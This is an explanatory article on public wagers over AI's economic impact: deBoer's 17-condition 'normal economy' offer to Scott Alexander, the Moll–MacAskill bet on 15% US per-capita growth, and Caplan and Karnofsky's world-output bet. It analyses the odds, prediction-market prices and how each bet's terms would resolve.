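# Can bets on extreme economic outcomes settle disagreements about AI risk?

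## What are people betting on, and what is a bet supposed to settle?

People who disagree about how disruptive or dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) will be have begun to bet publicly, mostly as named individuals, on whether AI will push output, employment or another major economic measure far outside its historical range by a stated date. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" for three years, as Precariat Musings reported in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). In August 2026 five people, including the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, staked a total of $300,000 on whether US output per person would grow by 15% within a year at some point by the end of 2033. Moll's website gives the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven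 Growth* (2026).

DeBoer chose the economy as the test because he considered economic terms "more-or-less objective and measurable", as he put it in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. He thought words such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) let people change the criteria later. Alexander replied that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years to reach the economy. He was willing to make the same bet for 2036. The two may hardly have disagreed about what would happen by 2029.

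### Four claims about AI

Disputes of this kind tend to run together four claims:

- AI will cause human extinction, or humans will permanently lose control to it.
- AI will transform the economy, changing output, employment or incomes on a scale with few precedents.
- AI will do so soon, within years and not several decades.
- AI will be an ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the internet.

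An economic bet directly tests the claims about transformation and speed, but only together. If US growth first reached 15% in 2036, MacAskill's side would already have paid, even though it had been right about transformation and wrong only about the date. The bet tests the ordinary-technology claim less directly. Fast growth would be strong evidence against that claim, but slow growth would fit both it and the view that something extraordinary is still coming. The bet's terms do not include extinction or loss of control.

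Alexander himself thinks AGI could arrive years before rapid economic growth. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He separately gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten years to go from an AI that could do those jobs to AI actually doing half of them. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Someone who believed this exact scenario would expect the fast-growth side to lose the August bet.

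In the same essay, Alexander separately estimates the chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate the human population. He says 20%, given the effort companies now put into safety, and 50% if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage. The gap between those figures depends on what AI systems would want and how companies train them, and GDP statistics contain very little information about either.

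The ordinary-technology claim is compatible with AI having large effects. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects it to take decades to "work its ultimate magic". Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad, so their bet covers both cases. Karnofsky wins if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product (the world's annual output of goods and services, adjusted for inflation) is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. He would receive the same $5,000 for a boom that harmed nobody as for a catastrophe.

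### The case for betting

The argument for settling intellectual disputes with money is older than the dispute about AI. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, made it in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He complained that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story and too little for being right, since publications, grants and tenure all depend on what other insiders think today. He cites a challenge from about 1651, with a stake of 300 florins, made by chemical physicians, whom the British medical schools would not allow to teach. They proposed to divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat one half themselves, leave the other half to the schools, and compare the number of funerals.

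Hanson wanted to turn such challenges into a standing institution, which he called "idea futures". People would now call it a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk, and the buyers can trade the coupons separately. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the price represents a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32%. Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later ran a prediction market to forecast which psychology papers would fail to replicate, as Marginal Revolution recounts in *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015).

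The AI bets are much smaller in scale. Many traders can use what they know to correct a market price, whereas the odds in a private bet are only what a few people agreed to. Hanson did count a bet between two people as a market, though "a very thin" one. Only part of his case applies to such a bet, which may do four distinct things: force a precise statement, reveal confidence, create a record and change minds.

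Bettors get precision before any other benefit, because they need exact terms before they can bet. Caplan first describes his disagreement with Karnofsky in ordinary language, dismisses that description as "vague poetry", and then gives the literal wording of their bet. This benefit does not depend on who wins, and it may not depend on money either. One commenter on deBoer's offer valued the bet because it would set specific conditions for both men's predictions, and said he did not care whether they put money on it. But another commenter there expected such bets to end in endless lawyering over definitions.

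The stake matters more when a bet is meant to show confidence. In the Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that betting costs bluffers more than it costs other people, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He was defending the forecaster Nate Silver, whose model gave Barack Obama a high probability of re-election. Silver had offered a bet to one of his critics, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, where his blog appeared, had objected. Tabarrok also thought that a bet could prove Silver's neutrality, because at the odds implied by his model, then between 3 and 4 to 1, Silver should have been content to let a coin toss decide which candidate he bet on.

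In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok judged that neither side of the August 2026 bet was bluffing and that the disagreement was genuine, and he said that he would side with Moll. If he is right, the stakes helped confirm that the bettors were sincere, but they did not persuade him to take the other side. Even sincerity has to be inferred, because someone who has hedged a bet elsewhere can make it without believing in it, as Tabarrok discusses in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*.

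In Econlib's *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player may win by luck, and a record of many bets to a tennis ranking. He had by then won 14 bets out of 14. How impressive that is depends on how likely he was to win each one. Someone with a 50% chance in each of 14 independent bets would win them all about once in 16,000 attempts, while someone with a 90% chance in each would do so about 23% of the time. A reader of Caplan's blog observed that he mostly bets on the status quo and finds people who will give him even odds. Winning that way still takes judgment, at least about when other people are overconfident, but it less clearly demonstrates knowledge of a particular subject such as AI.

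How much a betting record shows also depends on how independent the bets are. Hanson's main example of a record is Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles, who bet against a bookmaker that took its odds from the British weather service. Over six months he made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between one in 200 and one in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were. The problem is worse for bets on AI, because a dozen wagers on explosive growth in the same decade would mostly win or lose together.

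Corbyn's case also bears on whether bets change minds. The bookmaker adjusted its odds, but the weather service, whose opinion Corbyn wanted to change, kept refusing to make even token bets with him. In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021), Caplan says that isolated bets prove nothing, but they "tip the argumentative scales in favor of the winner". He draws a much stronger conclusion about people who will not bet at all, and takes their refusal as a sign that deep down they know they do not know what they are talking about.

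The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees with nearly all of this. By Caplan's account, Cowen thinks that bets have no epistemic value, and asks why anyone with real foresight about the economy doesn't make a fortune in financial markets. Caplan answers with an example. Suppose he knows that unemployment will fall to 4%, and stock prices already reflect the fall. He can't profit from buying stocks, but he can still win money from an acquaintance who expects unemployment to stay high. The example counts against the claim that bets are worthless, because the bet exposes the acquaintance's error. But as one of Caplan's readers noticed, the winner in this example knows only what stock prices already reflected.

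In Econlib's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan quotes Cowen's further worry that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan answers that the tax falls on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. That answer seems too hasty for AI risk, where a person might reasonably hold a view that nobody knows how to turn into a bet.

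### Odds and implied probability

The arithmetic of a bet is short. Suppose that a person risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* if some event happens, and believes that the event has probability *p*. The expected winnings are *p* × *b* and the expected losses are (1 − *p*) × *a*. The two are equal when

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the break-even, or implied, probability. Even odds (1:1) give 1/2, or 50%. The August 2026 bet has odds of 1:4, which give 1/5, or 20%, because the fast-growth side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his odds are 1:5, which give 1/6, or about 16.7%. The table shows the average profit or loss per dollar risked that someone betting on the event should expect, depending on how likely they think the event is.

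| Odds | Break-even probability | Believes 10% | Believes 25% | Believes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | −$0.80 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 |
| 1:4 | 20% | −$0.50 | +$0.25 | +$2.00 |
| 1:5 | 16.7% | −$0.40 | +$0.50 | +$2.60 |

Accepting a bet shows whether a person's probability is above or below the break-even point, but not how far from it. At 1:4 odds, MacAskill's side should believe that the chance of 15% growth is above 20%, and Moll's side that it is below 20%. That would be true if the two sides believed 21% and 19%, or 90% and 1%. The 20% in the written terms is the break-even probability the parties agreed on, and it need not be anyone's forecast.

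Hanson reads odds in the same one-sided way. He imagines Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists of his time rejected, offering a token bet at 1:4, and takes the offer to mean that Wegener saw "at least" a 20% chance of vindication. Tabarrok's coin toss for Silver is different, because someone willing to take either side at the same odds must hold a probability close to the break-even number. None of the AI bettors has made such an offer.

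The side someone takes also doesn't reveal their reasoning. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning his three-year bet, so if Alexander had matched the $5,000, Kling would have expected to make $1,000 on average by taking deBoer's side. Yet Kling rejects deBoer's scepticism about AI and thinks that many or all of deBoer's benchmarks will be breached within six or eight years.

The formula also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. This is harmless for a bet on the weather, but it is a much stronger assumption for a bet on an event that could make everyone rich or destroy the financial system.

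### Far-tail forecasts

The AI bets are about outcomes far outside the normal historical range, which most people consider unlikely. Forecasts about such outcomes are called far-tail forecasts, after the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution. How thin the tails are in this case depends on the historical record of the US economy.

Since 1948, annual US real GDP growth has ranged from −2.6% (2009) to 8.7% (1950), according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of the official table. Since 2000, growth has exceeded 4.1% only in 2021, when the economy grew by 6.2% after shrinking in the first year of the pandemic. Growth in 2025 was 2.1%. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in about 28 years, compared with about five years at 15%.

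Growth of 15% has an American precedent. Real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943, as the country mobilised for the Second World War. The levels in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* confirm these rates, rising from $1,428 billion in 1940 to $2,339 billion in 1943 in 2017 dollars, an increase of 64%. In 1946, after the war, output fell by 11.6%. These figures are for total output, whereas the August bet uses output per person, which grows more slowly when the population is rising. Some years in the 1930s also had very fast growth, but the economy was recovering lost output. Growth of 12.9% in 1936 did little more than return it to its 1929 size.

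DeBoer's threshold of 18% unemployment is above anything in the post-war record, though not by a wide margin. The pandemic pushed the rate to about 15% in 2020, and before then the monthly rate had not reached 11% since the late 1940s. One commenter on his offer preferred to set the threshold by a formula, and proposed a bet that annual US growth would not exceed 28%, about one and a half times the 1942 record.

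An outcome can be historically extreme without everyone considering it improbable. The fast-growth side of the August bet presumably gives its outcome a probability above 20%, and the bet is possible because the other side disagrees. Historical ranges also matter because an ordinary recession or recovery could decide a bet whose threshold is near the normal range, so bettors who want to test claims about AI have to set the threshold further out. DeBoer complained in a comment on Kling's article that he found it difficult to choose thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not also cross.

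## Can a list of economic indicators define a normal economy?

DeBoer dealt with the difficulty of choosing a threshold by listing 17 conditions and promising to pay if any of them did not hold on 14 February 2029. He made the offer at a time of bold predictions. Precariat Musings quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who expected AI to fully automate most white-collar tasks "within the next 12 to 18 months".

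DeBoer chose economic data partly because he dislikes the word AGI. He also argues, in the passage that Kling quotes, that if AI is about to revolutionise everything, large changes should appear somewhere in the national statistics, perhaps as lost jobs, soaring productivity, falling pay for knowledge workers or extreme concentrations of wealth. He did not ask his opponent to predict where they would appear. Several of his conditions set both upper and lower limits, so either a boom or a slump could make him lose the bet.

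He also makes a historical argument in an interview about the offer, summarized in TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). He says the internet and the smartphone profoundly changed daily life, yet GDP and productivity now grow at nearly the same rates as in the mid-1990s. On this view, a technology can matter a great deal and still leave the economy normal.

The table groups the conditions as deBoer did. Its last column shows how likely traders thought it was, as of 19 April 2026, that each condition would hold. These estimates come from *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, a page on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money.

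| Group | Condition | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| | Labour force participation at ages 25–54 is at least 68% | 87% |
| | No "BLS occupational category" has lost 50% or more of its jobs | 71% |
| Growth and productivity | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| | Productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year, or 20% over three years | 78% |
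| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
| | Consumer price inflation has averaged between −2% and +18% a year | 89% |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| | The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35% | 87% |
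| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45% | 85% |
| | The real median wage in computer and mathematical occupations is down by at most 60% | 92% |
| | Graduates' median earnings are at least 30% above those of people with only a high-school education | 87% |
| Inequality | The Gini coefficient (0 if all incomes are equal, 1 if one person receives everything) is below 0.60 | 92% |
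| | The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| | The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| | Median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

DeBoer named a single sum, $5,000, and mentioned no odds in his list of conditions or in the part of the offer that Precariat Musings quotes. Presumably each man would have staked $5,000 at even odds, so the bet would break even if the chance of all 17 conditions holding together were 50%.

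### Too loose and too strict

Critics objected that most of the thresholds are so extreme that an enormous upheaval would still count as normal. But they also noted that a change in one small occupation might lose deBoer the bet.

Unemployment of 17% would count as normal under these terms, though it would be the highest US rate since the Depression. The rate peaked at 24.9% in 1933 and at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, according to an article by Stanford's business school. Share prices could also halve, or professional and business services could lose a third of their jobs, and the economy would still count as normal. Many of the conditions apply only on the closing date, so unemployment could reach 25% in 2027 and deBoer would still win if it had fallen back to 18% by February 2029.

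The GDP condition looks just as loose in the other direction. It allows growth of 35% in three years, or about 10.5% a year. One trader on Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, which covers the whole list, said people would notice such growth in their neighbours' new cars and the food on their own tables.

But the productivity condition is much tighter, so deBoer's definition of normal rules out more growth than his critics recognized. Productivity means output per hour worked, so with total hours unchanged, deBoer would lose if GDP grew by more than about 20% over the three years, or roughly 6.3% a year. That is still three times the growth rate of 2025, but much less absurd than the GDP limit. A single year of 15% growth in output per person, the threshold in the August 2026 bet, would almost certainly break the 8% annual limit on productivity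 growth.

The condition about occupations worried people most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes US employment figures, sorts workers into 23 major groups, such as healthcare support. It divides these into successively narrower groups, down to more than 800 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. DeBoer did not say which level he meant by "category". One trader on Manifold assumed he meant the major groups, and another replied that the agency's own manual uses the word for narrower ones.

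The number of job categories greatly affects the chance that at least one of them loses half its jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each category has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so within three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 2% with 23 categories and about 55% with 800.

For the major groups, a small probability seems right. As one trader pointed out, the largest change the BLS projects for any of them from 2024 to 2034 is a 12.4% rise. Small occupations can change much faster, and another trader thought interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable to AI. Kling warned deBoer that he could lose because some tiny sub-category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, zeshen took deBoer's side on every condition except this one, for the same reason. A reader of deBoer's offer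 suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have removed most of the problem.

One Manifold trader complained that conditions this broad made the wager self-defeating, and another answered, "so bet then". The first trader refused to take either side because the bet had both faults. The trader argued that deBoer would win if growth stayed just inside his limits, even though such growth would be extraordinary and would support Alexander's view of AI. Alexander could win because of mass lay-offs in one occupation, even if there was no wider disruption, which would fit deBoer's view. The refusal seems reasonable, since the objection was that winning would not show who had been right.

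### The arithmetic of 17 conditions

The probability that a whole list of conditions will hold can be much lower than the probability of any one of them. If the conditions are independent, it is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(all 17 hold) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₇.

If the 17 conditions are independent and each has a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. It is 84% if each condition has a 99% chance, 42% at 95%, and 17% at 90%. To break even on average in an even-odds bet, deBoer would need to be about 96% sure of each condition. He could therefore have a substantial chance of losing even if nearly every threshold looks very safe on its own.

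The odds of deBoer winning depend on how safe the "very safe" conditions are. One trader called the bet an easy win for him and gave each condition, except perhaps the occupational one, at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If so, there is at least a 98% chance that the other 16 would all hold, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on what "category" means in the occupational condition.

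Manifold's traders put the chance that all 17 conditions would hold at 60% on 18 February 2026 and 61% on 23 February. Kling had separately guessed about 60%. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all 17 would hold would also be about 60%, but the traders did not think the individual conditions were that likely to hold. Multiplying the prices in the table gives a joint probability of about 8%.

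The traders' estimates can be consistent despite the gap between 8% and 61%. Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions gives the chance that all of them hold only when the conditions are independent, and these are closely connected. A depression would raise unemployment while reducing GDP and share prices. Rapid automation might raise productivity and profits while cutting white-collar employment and increasing inequality. Conditions that tend to fail together also tend to hold together, so the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities.

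Every future in which all 17 conditions hold is also one in which no occupational category has halved, so if the probability that no category has halved is 71%, the probability that all 17 conditions hold cannot be higher. The lowest single price is therefore a ceiling on the price of the whole list, however strongly the conditions are correlated. The February price of 61% and the April price of 71% come from different dates, but the occupational condition was already at 71% on Manifold on 8 March.

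Taken at face value, these prices also imply that most of deBoer's risk came from the occupational condition. He had a 39% chance of losing, made up of a 29% chance that the occupational condition would fail, alone or with others, and a 10% chance that it would hold but another condition would fail.

They also imply that if deBoer loses, an average of about six conditions would fail. The chances of failure in the table add up to 230%, so on average 2.3 conditions would fail across all possible futures, whether or not the conditions are correlated. If at least one fails in only 39% of those futures, the average number of failures within that 39% is 2.3 divided by 0.39, or about six. With 17 independent conditions, each with a 97% chance of holding, deBoer would have nearly the same chance of losing, but exactly one condition would fail in more than three-quarters of his losses. A joint price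 of about 60% could therefore reflect a risk of general upheaval or a risk that one stray indicator crosses its line, and a loss would be much stronger evidence about AI in the first case.

However, the prices for individual conditions are probably too low. They imply an 8% chance that the real median wage in computing jobs will fall by more than 60% in three years, which is hard to believe. Traders have little reason to tie up play money until 2029 to correct a price from 92% to 99%, and one said he did not make long-term bets. If most of the true risks are smaller, a typical loss would involve fewer than six failed conditions, and the occupational condition would account for even more of the risk of losing.

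The joint price has its own weaknesses. One trader placed an order to bet against deBoer whenever the price reached 66%, and offered more money if anyone wanted it. In such a small market, that could hold the price down. An automated account, which another trader said was running on the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, posted a much higher estimate of 85–90%.

### Catastrophes unrelated to AI

Many people told deBoer that 18% unemployment was too high a threshold for him ever to lose on. He gave two answers in his comment on Kling's article. He had thought the whole point was that AI would soon put a great many people out of work, in which case 18% was not much to ask. He also pointed to the 15% unemployment of the pandemic. A threshold of 12% would have made him pay for another one. (TBPN's summary attaches the 15% to the 2008 financial crisis, but the rate peaked at 10% then.)

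A shock unrelated to AI could push unemployment past even deBoer's 18% limit. When the pandemic began, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis warned that unemployment might reach 32%, as Stanford GSB recounts. It peaked at less than half that, but a somewhat worse shock would have pushed it above 18%. A higher limit would make this less likely but would miss more of AI's real effects. If AI raised unemployment from 4% to 12% and kept it there, few people would call the economy normal, but deBoer's condition would still hold easily.

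One of Kling's readers suggested instead excluding economic catastrophes that were not mostly attributable to AI. The bettors could then agree on much tighter thresholds, perhaps 10% unemployment, without worrying about pandemics and wars. But somebody would have to decide whether AI had caused most of the damage.

Alexander has used a version of this approach. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of his prediction markets, includes one on whether US GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity will visibly break from its trend by 2028 in a way that "most economists attribute directly to the effects of AI". Traders put the chance at 42% in June 2026. Economists would judge causation, and a much smaller change would count than under deBoer's terms. The wording doesn't specify how to determine what most economists think, or what happens if they still disagree when the market closes.

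Economists might well still be arguing about the cause. Suppose that AI companies fail to earn back what they have invested, share prices collapse and a recession follows. AI would have caused the recession by being less useful than investors hoped, which is closer to deBoer's view than to Alexander's. Or suppose that an ordinary recession leads firms to dismiss workers, and the firms then buy AI systems instead of rehiring them. Both the recession and AI would have contributed to the loss of jobs, and no official data series separates their effects. Company statements would not help much either because, as deBoer notes, firms would rather attribute job cuts to AI than admit to bloat or poor planning.

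A reader of Alexander's June essay proposed checking instead whether unemployment and productivity rise together. This is a better sign of automation than unemployment alone, because machines that replace workers should leave output intact. But average productivity can also rise in a recession if the jobs lost are mostly less productive ones. The bettors could leave hard cases to a named arbitrator, but deBoer chose economic data so that the result would not depend on anyone's interpretation.

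### Did Alexander retreat?

Alexander answered DeBoer's proposed bet with an offer to make "the same bet for 2036", but they did not reach an agreement. Precariat Musings describes this offer as accepting the wager with a longer deadline. TBPN's summary of the same offer says that Alexander "balked" and proposed ten years instead, and it describes the bet as unsettled.

DeBoer saw the reply as a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and then retreats to a more modest one when challenged. He had some grounds for suspicion. His offer called Alexander a signatory of "the AGI 2027 thing", apparently meaning *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. A reader who knew only the title could easily think Alexander expected the upheaval to begin within a year or two.

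Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten of 11 June 2026 gives numbers against which the charge can be checked. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gives a 25% chance that what he calls the diffusion gap, the time from AGI to AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs, will be shorter than three years. He expects a longer gap mainly because of regulation, and he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs.

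Multiplying Alexander's two 25% figures gives a 6.25% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and that AI is doing half of all knowledge work within the following three years, or by about the end of 2030. DeBoer's bet would have closed in February 2029, almost two years earlier. If Alexander's probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he gives, the chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by the bet's closing date is about 4%.

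These calculations assume that an early AGI is no more likely than a late one to spread quickly. An early one might be more likely to, because Alexander thinks AI might organise its own adoption, and progress rapid enough to produce AGI by 2027 might also produce AI that could do this. The true figure might therefore be well above 4%. But under his definitions, AI cannot be doing half of knowledge work until AGI has arrived, so the figure cannot be higher than the chance that AGI arrives by February 2029, which is a little under 30% on his numbers.

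The calculations also equate AI doing half of knowledge work with deBoer losing, which is their weakest assumption. Alexander needed only one of the 17 conditions to fail, and a recession or the collapse of a small occupation might have been enough. He was therefore probably more likely to win than to be right about knowledge work. Even so, traders who could consider every way a condition might fail gave him only a 39% chance of winning. At that probability, matching deBoer's $5,000 would have cost him $1,100 on average. Turning down the three-year bet at even odds fits his stated view, and it would have been sensible even for someone who agreed with the traders.

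The June essay appeared four months after the offer, so it cannot prove what Alexander believed in February, but it is consistent with the early-2030s median in his original reply. The charge of retreat would be more serious against someone like Suleyman, whose forecast of 12 to 18 months would expire long before February 2029.

Alexander's June numbers fit the refusal better than the counter-offer. By the same method, there is only about a 19% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2036, and only a slightly better than even chance that even AGI will arrive by then. He would want an even-odds bet for that date only if he expected much smaller changes to break one of the conditions.

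The bet could not keep the same thresholds if it ran for ten years. If productivity grew by just over 1.8% a year, its total growth would exceed the 20% limit by 2036, and GDP would exceed its 35% limit if it grew by a little over 3% a year. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, according to TBPN. The two men would have had to renegotiate most of the list, and until they did, Alexander's willingness to make "the same bet" for 2036 revealed little about how much disruption he expected.

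DeBoer's other target was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. TBPN's summary overstates this as a prediction that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. Most of Amodei's unemployment range is below deBoer's threshold, and part of his forecast period falls after the bet's closing date. If AI alone had raised unemployment to 15% by February 2029, Amodei's forecast would have come true, and deBoer's unemployment condition would still hold.

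## How do you write a growth bet that can be resolved?

Moll and MacAskill used one number from one official table instead of a list like deBoer's, and they agreed on terms in about two days. Moll posted his proposal on X on 14 August 2026, MacAskill replied with his own terms the same day, and Moll posted the agreed version on 15 August. Caplan and Karnofsky spent about a month on their bet, which uses no official table.

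| | August 2026 bet | Caplan–Karnofsky bet |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak | Real gross world product (GWP) is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it |
| Time allowed for the change | One year | Up to 20 years |
| Deadline | Last quarter of 2033 | End of 2044 |
| Stakes | $60,000 against $240,000 | $1,000 against $5,000 |
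| Measure | Official US series | Output "conceptually, as opposed to officially" |
| Who decides | The published figure, or an arbiter if the parties disagree | Caplan, with three named substitutes |
| Must AI be the cause? | No | No |

### The clauses of the August bet

On the fast-growth side, MacAskill staked $10,000 and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho $200,000. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* names the exact series, a quarterly one from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. If *y*(Q) is real GDP per person in quarter Q, the fast-growth side wins as soon as

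*y*(Q) ≥ 1.15 × (the highest *y* in any quarter up to Q − 4),

where Q − 4 is the same quarter one year earlier.

Comparing output with its previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as an explosion. Suppose that output per person peaks at $70,000, falls to $56,000 in a depression, and recovers to $66,000 a year later. That growth of almost 18% would pass a simple year-on-year test, but people would still be producing about 6% less than before the depression. Under the agreed test, output per person would have to reach $80,500.

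A depression can leave room for a large rebound, as it did in the 1930s. An official US table, *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items*, puts output per person at $6,746 in 1929 and $4,897 in 1932, in 1996 dollars. Output per person then had to rise by 38% to return to its 1929 level.

The peak clause could also delay a genuine win. If AI raised output by 30% in a year from the same $56,000, output would reach $72,800, only 4% above the old peak. But at that pace output would pass $80,500 within another six months, so the delay would matter only close to the deadline.

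The boom of the early 1940s would almost certainly have met the criterion. Output per person grew by about 16.6% in 1941, 17.6% in 1942 and 15.4% in 1943, based on Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for total output and population growth of a little over 1% a year. These are annual averages, and the official quarterly series begins only in 1947, so nobody can run the exact test. But if output per person averaged 17.6% more in 1942 than in 1941, at least one quarter of 1942 must have been at least that far above the same quarter of 1941. Output per person had passed its 1929 peak by 1940 and was still climbing, so the peak clause would hardly have mattered.

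Another mobilisation on that scale would win the bet for MacAskill's side, even if AI played no part in it. The bettors could have required AI to be the cause, but then they would have needed a way to identify AI in the national accounts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that this is difficult because statisticians record AI within broader categories, such as semiconductors, software and IT services. US growth has not come near 15% in any year since the war, so leaving out the cause seems a reasonable way to keep the rule simple.

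The threshold is high even by the standards of AI companies. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes three scenarios from Anthropic's economics team, none of which is a prediction. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge tasks autonomously and US growth reaches 15% a year. That figure is for total output, so if the population grew by 0.5% that year, output per person would grow by 14.4% and MacAskill's side would still not win.

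MacAskill posted the clause that counts only human beings in the population. If official statisticians counted AI systems as people, and there were as many of them as humans, measured output per person would halve even though nobody was producing less. This may never happen, but ruling it out takes only a sentence. Moll had posted the clause about the previous peak, so each man posted a clause that protected his own side of the bet.

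### Estimates, revisions and the missing arbiter

Official figures change after publication. BEA normally issues three estimates of each quarter's GDP over three months. Under the bet, any release that shows a qualifying quarter settles the matter at once, so the fast-growth side could win in 2030 even if the economy crashed in 2031. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, however, the parties go by the third estimate for that quarter. A first estimate of 15.1% would not settle the bet, but one of 15.6% would, even if BEA cut it to 14.9% two months later.

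A margin of half a percentage point on either side looks ample for ordinary revisions between estimates. In *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)*, BEA raised its growth figure by 0.1 percentage points, to 4.4%. Since that is an annual rate, the revision changed the level of GDP by only about 0.025%.

However, the same quarter had no third estimate. BEA cancelled the first estimate after a government shutdown and published only two. BEA (2025) announced that the second of these would be "the equivalent of a third estimate". Most bettors would probably accept that, but one about to lose $200,000 might object that the terms say "third".

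Revisions also continue long after the third estimate, and the terms treat the two sides differently. Once the bet has settled, no revision can reopen it, so the loser can't spend years hoping that new data will return the money. Until then, any BEA release counts. If an annual revision in 2032 raised growth for a quarter of 2030 from 14% to 16%, MacAskill's side would apparently win immediately, and a later downward revision could not reverse the win.

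The definition of GDP will probably change too. In the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*, the Cambridge economist says that the System of National Accounts, the international framework for measuring GDP, had a major revision in 2025 that countries will implement over the next few years. The new rules make AI a distinct type of software and treat data as an asset. Coyle had hoped for more and calls the change very incremental. BEA usually recalculates past years when it changes a definition, so the effect on measured growth should be small.

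A neutral arbiter would decide if BEA abandoned the series or the parties disagreed about a result. The parties have not chosen one, which is the weakest part of an otherwise careful document. It is easy to agree on a fair-minded person before anyone knows which side will need the ruling. During a dispute, each side would have a reason to reject the other's candidate, and the terms provide no way to break the deadlock.

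### Four times or half

Karnofsky's break-even probability of 16.7% is for either a boom or a collapse, so you can't tell from the odds how likely he thinks each one is.

For the boom, GWP has to quadruple in the 20 years from 2024 to 2044. If it grows at a constant rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)²⁰ = 4, so *g* is about 7.2% a year, which doubles GWP every ten years. Growth could also be uneven. If the world economy grew by 3% a year until 2039, it could still quadruple by growing at almost 21% a year for the last five years.

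The same future could produce different winners in the two bets, because the August bet tests for a sudden acceleration and Karnofsky's tests how much the world economy grows by 2044. If the United States and the rest of the world both grew by 8% every year, Karnofsky would win but MacAskill would lose. If both instead grew by 16% in one year before 2034 and by 3% in every other year, MacAskill would win, because US output per person would rise by about 15.4% in the fast year (assuming the population grew by 0.5%). Karnofsky would lose, because GWP would only have about doubled by 2044.

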